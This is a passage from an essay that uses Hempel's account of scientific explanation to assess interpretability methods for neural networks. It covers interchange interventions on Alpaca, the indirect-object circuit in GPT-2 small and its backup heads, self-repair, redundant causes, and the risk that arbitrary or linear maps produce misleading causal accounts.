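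Alpaca's 90% is a share of swaps, and we don't need it to know what would have happened in a case that somebody has tested. If the network output 12 after a swap, it would have done so even if every other swap had failed. For an untested swap, the percentage gives at best a 90% chance of agreement. This estimate has the same weakness as the one for John Jones's recovery, because the swap may belong to a narrower class in which agreement is much rarer.

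The percentage supports a claim about swaps in general. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen swaps agree, the share among all swaps of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. This calculation assumes the researchers decided beforehand how many swaps to try. If they keep checking and stop when the number looks good, they will tend to overstate the share. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose statistical guarantees hold whenever the researchers stop.

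To support a generalisation such as "this state holds x + y, other things being equal", we need to look at the failures. Suppose two networks add numbers from 1 to 10, and the swap succeeds 90% of the time in both. In the first network, it fails whenever x is 10 in the base. In the second, the failures have no pattern. For the first network, we can say exactly where the algorithm applies and investigate what happens when x is 10. An explanation that cites the sum could then fit the generalisation. For the second, we know only how often the swap fails.

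The meaning of a score also depends on how many swaps should change the output. If the algorithm predicts no change for 60% of the swaps, a part of the network that does nothing will score 60%. A score of 90% could then mean that the algorithm is right about all of these swaps but only three quarters of the swaps that should change the output.

Alpaca's mistakes explain little of its disagreement with the algorithm that checks both limits, even though the algorithm never makes any. When Wu and colleagues used only prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, agreement rose only from 86% to 88%. On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, agreement was still 71%, which suggests that Alpaca often used the same method there and narrowly missed the right answer.

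Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm with 70% agreement is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose using different algorithms for different inputs. Some inputs can also be assigned a trivial algorithm, which leaves unspecified how the network computes the answer. The trivial algorithm always agrees with the network but explains nothing, so researchers have to choose between describing more inputs and describing them more accurately. In a logic task with 64 inputs, none of the algorithms they combined agreed perfectly with the network on more than half of the inputs, but one combination did so on 88%.

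The procedure assigns inputs to algorithms by looking at which swaps succeeded, so it produces a list of inputs rather than a condition that one could apply to new ones. With only 64 inputs this hardly matters, because the list can include them all. For a language model, relying on such a list would be too much like what the runner does in adding an exception after each failure.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

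Goodman also thought that the known instances of a law, unlike those of an accidental truth, give us reason to expect the same of new cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding three bald members of a school board gives us no reason to expect that a fourth will be bald. So when we ask whether the results of swaps extend to new prompts, we are asking whether the claim they support is more like a law or an accidental truth.

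Wu and colleagues tested this. They found the directions for the lower-limit check using only the range $5.49 to $8.49, then tried the same directions on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Agreement was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. For the algorithm that checks both limits, agreement fell only from 86% to 83%, both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

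The same search on a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, still found directions with up to 69% agreement, about what one gets by always guessing the more common answer. This agreement fell to zero in the tests with new ranges, texts and answers. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the 90% agreement, because a search can produce agreement by chance on the prompts it was optimised for but is unlikely to do so on different ones.

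The position-only view of lists didn't extend so well. The evidence for it was strong for lists of two or three clauses, but every clause in those lists is at or near an end, so they couldn't show what happens in the middle of a list of 20. The newer account has limits too, although, as with scaling laws, its form held up better than its constants. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the clauses, the three mechanisms survived a tenfold increase in length. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence and the position had become very imprecise in the first half of the list.

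*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes how models keep track of which objects are in which boxes after the contents of the boxes are swapped once. It leaves open whether the same circuit works for two swaps, or for an ordinary story where the boxes aren't labelled with letters.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar problem with tests of what models can do. If people will mostly use a model to judge reviews of romantic comedies, a fair test should contain many such reviews. In the same way, a swap experiment on price ranges is good evidence about price ranges, but someone who wants to know how Alpaca compares numbers in general would also have to try dates, temperatures and ages.

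### States that no prompt produces

When both inputs to N are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. If we then set h₂ to 0, N outputs 2. This counterfactual is true, but it describes what N does in a state that none of its four inputs produces, and N never outputs 2 without the intervention.

Geiger and colleagues' theory avoids part of this problem. Their map gives a meaning only to activations that some input produces. If researchers turn a feature down to a negative multiple of its usual value, as in the Dallas experiments, the result may not correspond to any value of a variable in the algorithm. A swap can also create a new combination of activations, even though the activations it inserts come from a real run. In N, h₂ = 0 occurs on three of the four inputs, but never together with h₁ = 2.

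Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is a general problem. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The same thing can happen with almost any other shape. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect for three common methods, including swaps in Alpaca, and all three produced states that differed from the natural ones.

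This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its three hidden units is active for some A's, another for the remaining A's, and the third for no natural input. To turn a B into an A, they add the average difference between the two classes, which is a standard way to steer. The answer changes to A, but for one kind of B it changes only because the third unit becomes active. No real A activates that unit, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the experiment had revealed how the network recognises A's.

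An edit can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, the edited state still gives the answer A when a signal from the context is weak. Once the signal passes 0.75, the answer becomes C, although the unedited network would need a stronger signal to give C. Testing the edit only in contexts with a weak signal would not reveal this difference.

These networks are artificial, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that published results are wrong. They reran the Alpaca experiment with a penalty for unnatural states. A mild penalty made the states more natural without lowering the agreement. This is encouraging, though they warn that even a small departure from natural states could activate a hidden route. In a further experiment on artificial data, the more the swapped states differed from natural ones, the worse the results transferred to new classes.

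*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, can help researchers notice the problem. It measures how far a patched activation lies from those in normal runs and flags distances above 2. It then classifies the departure as harmless if the patch had little effect and as "pernicious" if the effect was large. This classification seems too quick, because a patch that changed a real cause would also be likely to have a large effect. The threshold also needs care, because without a correction for the number of dimensions, an ordinary point in a 100-dimensional space typically lies about 10 units from the average by this measure.

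In the addition network, we can compare the swapped state with natural ones. After the swap, the sum of the first two numbers should be 9 and the third number should be 3, a combination that prompts such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3) produce without any editing. Grant and colleagues' penalty works in much this way, pulling the swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same values. If the swapped state resembles the natural ones and leads to the same output through the same units, the experiment is evidence about how the network normally adds. If traces of the original 1 and 2 remain elsewhere and the network reaches 12 by an unusual route, it is still true that the network would have output 12, but this is poor evidence about how it gets 6 from (1, 2, 3).

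## What if a network has backups, or several accounts fit the same evidence?

Someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, and the rod gets longer. Hempel points out that this event has two complete D-N explanations. One uses the law that copper rods lengthen when heated, the other the law that they lengthen when stretched, and either is enough to derive that the rod got longer. But the rod would also have lengthened if it had only been heated or only been stretched. An explanation can therefore be complete even if the event would have happened without the factor it cites.

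Hempel calls such an event overdetermined and sees no defect in either explanation. Each omits one of the causes, but its conclusion is only that the rod got longer. To derive how much longer, we would need both causes and a law about their joint effect.

Michael Scriven gives a trickier example. In wartime, an atom bomb is falling towards a bridge when the underground movement blows up the bridge with dynamite. An atom bomb exploding just above a bridge always destroys it, so we could apparently explain the loss of the bridge by citing the bomb. Scriven wanted to exclude this explanation by requiring explanations to fit everything we know about the circumstances, including when the bridge fell. Hempel replied that this rule is unnecessary, because the explanation needs the false premise that a bridge was still standing when the pressure wave arrived. The rule is also far too strict, since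 nobody expects an explanation of the collapse to cover the shape of every fragment.

Philosophers call the second case preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have produced the same effect. Something similar happens in neural networks.

### Who gets the drink?

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this task, called indirect object identification. They describe three main steps:

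1. At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the text, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The whole circuit has 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. In the intact network, the right name scores an average of 3.56 points higher than the other name, and it scores higher in 99.3% of sentences. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This changed the average gap by 0.46 points, so they say the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance.

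This measures why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark, but counts an answer as right only if the correct name is the model's next token. By that standard, GPT-2 small gets 79.7% right. The circuit may explain why the model chose one name over the other without explaining why it produced a name at all.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all the name movers at once, and to their surprise the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

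"The model preferred 'Mary' because the name movers copied it" can be true even though the model would still have preferred "Mary" without them. An explanation that cited the backups would be like the one that cites the bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers before the name movers were turned off, so this case also partly resembles the copper rod case.

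A circuit can be faithful even if it omits the backups. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 points of the whole network's gap, closer than the full circuit did. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the small circuit and from the network, the network often did much better. They therefore propose a test of completeness, in which the circuit and the network must match after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so they tried only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads caused small mismatches. A search for the worst sets found a mismatch of 3.09 points, most of the original gap, so even the full circuit leaves something out.

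The account was better at predicting what the network would do with other prompts. If the network finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the network ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

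### Repairs that may not be repairs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave the model facts to complete, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

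In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several kinds of model running on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The other 0.3 is self-repair. Its size varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score was higher after the head was removed, so a rule such as "later layers restore 70%" would have many exceptions.

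"Repair" also covers several processes. Another part may take over the removed part's work, or a later part may stop cancelling the removed part's effect. For example, if an early part adds 1 to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup was involved.

A third process is purely arithmetical. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size. If it falls from 10 to 9, the contributions of everything else grow by 11%. Rushing and Nanda think this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, and they warn that more of the self-repair may turn out to be a side effect of putting the network into states it never normally reaches.

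*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that even without ablation, in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added. The correction gets stronger when the previous layer adds more. Some apparent repairs after an ablation may therefore just be the next layer no longer cancelling what the ablated layer would have added.

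Even the term "backup name mover" may be wrong, since Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names in ordinary text. Perhaps each layer does whatever work remains, and an earlier head has usually moved the name before the later heads run. This idea doesn't fit every case, since induction heads, for example, don't seem to have backups.

The kind of repair doesn't affect what would have happened without the head, because the score would have been 0.2 lower either way. But it matters a lot for explaining the answer, because only the first process involves a second potential cause.

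### Finding redundant causes

Most experiments on networks look for parts whose absence would have changed the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. For example, two circuits might each have units A and B and an output that is 1 if at least one unit is on. In the first circuit, both units are on. In the second, A is on and keeps B off, but B turns on if A turns off.

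| Experiment | Output if both are on | Output if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off A, hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who switched off one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Switching off both shows that they matter together, but gives the same result in either circuit. Only the last experiment distinguishes the circuits, and it shows that A was producing the output in the circuit with a backup.

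Researchers can do something like this by freezing later parts of the network, or by changing a head's influence along only some routes. But the result applies to a network that can't react to the change. In the second circuit, at least on this input, A and B are never both off unless someone intervenes.

Mueller notes that nobody had yet found a clear case in a large language model where several parts were fully active and any one would have been enough. Usually the parts' contributions add up, so removing one has at least a small effect. Whether that effect matters depends, as with the rod, on what we want to explain. Without its name movers, GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John", but by a different margin. Researchers can still miss redundant parts, because they often keep only parts whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a redundant part can easily fall below it.

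The Dallas prompt may also have a backup, the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by making them negative, which counts against the answer instead of just removing their support for it. Their results therefore don't show that setting "Texas" to zero would have changed the answer, since the direct route might have been enough to produce it.

One remedy is to remove several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. The 30 million features of the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. We can't save much effort by testing only the active features, because a backup may be inactive until the part it backs up is removed.

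It takes less computation to remove the most important part, check which parts matter now, and repeat. This works well for backups, but less well when both causes are fully active, because then neither looks important at the start.

Mueller also recommends turning parts *on* when they would normally be off. This takes only one run per part, and it would find both A and B. But it shows only what a part can do, so we can't use it to distinguish a backup from the part that actually caused the output.

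### The hiker and the boulder

Counterfactual dependence isn't transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since there would have been no danger without it.

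The same thing happens in a network if A activates B, B raises a score, and A also lowers that score by another route. So two well-tested arrows in a circuit diagram don't show that the output depends on the component where the first arrow starts. We can be more confident that it does if all of A's influence has to pass through B and A can give B any of its possible values. Mueller thinks this is rarely true of neurons, heads or features. It isn't true of "Texas" in the Dallas graph, because the direct route bypasses it.

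One response is to keep only the parts that affect the output, but this can leave a gap in the explanation. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their diagram had no arrows leading into that feature. Mueller traced what activated it instead of what affected the final answer, and found a sensible chain from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences.

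The search also found features for numbers in citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. Including every local influence would soon make the diagram unreadable, so Mueller suggests using more varied texts and keeping the influences that explain the most.

### One small network, 45,543 interpretations

So far, the problem has been a network with several causes of one output. Several accounts of the same network may also pass all the same tests.

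Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every acceptable account of a network small enough to check exhaustively. Like our toy network N, it had learned to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that did the task perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average in terms of simple logical operations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from an algorithm and searched for parts of the network that behave like its variables under swaps, which gave 159 perfect matches. Larger networks had even more acceptable accounts.

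We can see how this happens in N, which outputs h₁ − 2h₂. Here h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Let's count any output above 0.5 as a 1 and anything else as a 0. Here are four accounts of what N does:

| Account | Where N stores the result | Right on all inputs? | Right on all swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for "at least one" and for "both", then combine them | h₁ and h₂ separately | yes | yes |
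| Count the 1s, then check whether the count is one | h₁ and h₂ together | yes | yes |
| Work out the answer, then copy it | h₁ and h₂ together | yes | yes |
| Work out the answer, then copy it | h₁ alone | yes | no |

The last account predicts N's answers correctly when we don't intervene, because h₁ is 1 exactly when the answer is 1. But if we run N on the inputs 1 and 1 and change h₁ from 2 to 1, the account predicts an output of 1, while N gives 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0.

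The other three accounts pass every swap of the parts they mention. I don't think we have to choose between them. N's hidden units contain enough information to tell how many inputs are on, and that number determines the answer. The first account is more detailed, since it covers what happens when only one of the units changes.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers usually allow only simple maps between an algorithm and a network, such as a rotation of the layer's axes, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions.

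The main condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer. A map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, looks up what value the algorithm's variable should have, and arranges the swap so that the network gives the predicted output. Another condition is that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. N doesn't meet the main condition because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, so no map could find the value of x₁ from them.

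The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for the task with Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Their algorithm stores only whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. When the map was itself a small neural network, it reached 100% agreement even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Simpler, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after the model had been trained, roughly when it had learned the task.

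The powerful maps had limits in practice. On a different task, they reached only about 50% agreement for an algorithm that stores a copy of its first input. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small. On the task with Mary and John, agreement was low when the test used names that weren't in the map's training data.

### A patch that creates its own cause

A linear map can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how changing the activations along a single direction can have exactly the expected effect even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Consider a network with one input x and three hidden units:

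u = x, v = 0, w = x

output = 0·u + 2v + w

The output is always x, and only w contributes to it. The unit u varies with the input but has no effect, like the idle unit h₃ in our earlier example, and v could have an effect but is always 0.

Suppose we now copy the activation along the direction halfway between u and v from a run with x = 5 to a run with x = 1. This adds 2 to both u and v, so the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in u to switch on v, which is otherwise never active, so it only looks as if we had found where the network stores x.

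Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to store the position of a name, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect when editing facts, which may explain why researchers can change a model's answer by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. They also found a direction that passed further checks on how the model uses it, so they don't reject the method.

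Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is hard to get right. We can describe u and v by their sum p = u + v and their difference q = u − v. Both p and q normally equal x, and 2v = p − q. In this description, p does influence the output, but q normally cancels that influence. The patch changed p from 1 to 5 and left q at 1, so the two no longer cancelled. Makelov and colleagues recognise this alternative description but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would contain a pair that balances so exactly.

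Patrawala and colleagues found that layers partly cancel each other, so cancellation alone is a weak reason to call something an illusion. It seems better to remove the pair altogether. If we set both u and v to zero in the toy network, the output is still x for every input. However we describe the pair, the network doesn't need it to produce its normal output.

### Which counterfactuals survive?

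Restricting the maps rules out the lookup tables. If we require each variable in N to have its own unit, only the first of our three successful accounts remains. We can then say what would have happened if h₁ alone had been different. With a linear map, we can say what would have happened if the network's state had changed along one direction. But we learn about a stored variable from the swap only if the network stores it in the form we assumed, and some networks store numbers on circles. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Makelov's example also shows that requiring a linear map isn't enough.

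Testing an account on new inputs is a good way to catch maps that have only memorised their examples. Sutter's maps failed with new names, while the directions that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca in 2023 still worked with new price ranges. Passing the test supports claims about similar prompts and swaps that haven't been tested. More than one account can pass, though. N has only four possible inputs, and all three accounts are right about every one.

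We can also accept several explanations, as Hempel did. He noted that in a deterministic system we can derive the present state from the state at any earlier time, so there may be infinitely many explanations of it. Likewise, we can derive a network's output from the activations of any layer, and nobody would ask which layer gives the *real* explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Hempel is stricter because he also requires the premises to be true.

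If we accept several accounts, we can keep the counterfactuals they agree on. For example, all three accounts of N agree on what happens if we replace the whole hidden layer. We can also keep a claim that only one account makes, such as the first account's claim about changing h₁ alone, if somebody has tested it. If two accounts predict different results from the same intervention, they can't both be right, and we can test them by running the experiment.

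But even if we accept both explanations of why the rod lengthened, it would have stayed the same length only if it had been neither heated nor stretched. For "Mary", the corresponding claim is about a network without its name movers and without whatever would have replaced them, which may include more than the eight heads that Wang and colleagues identified.
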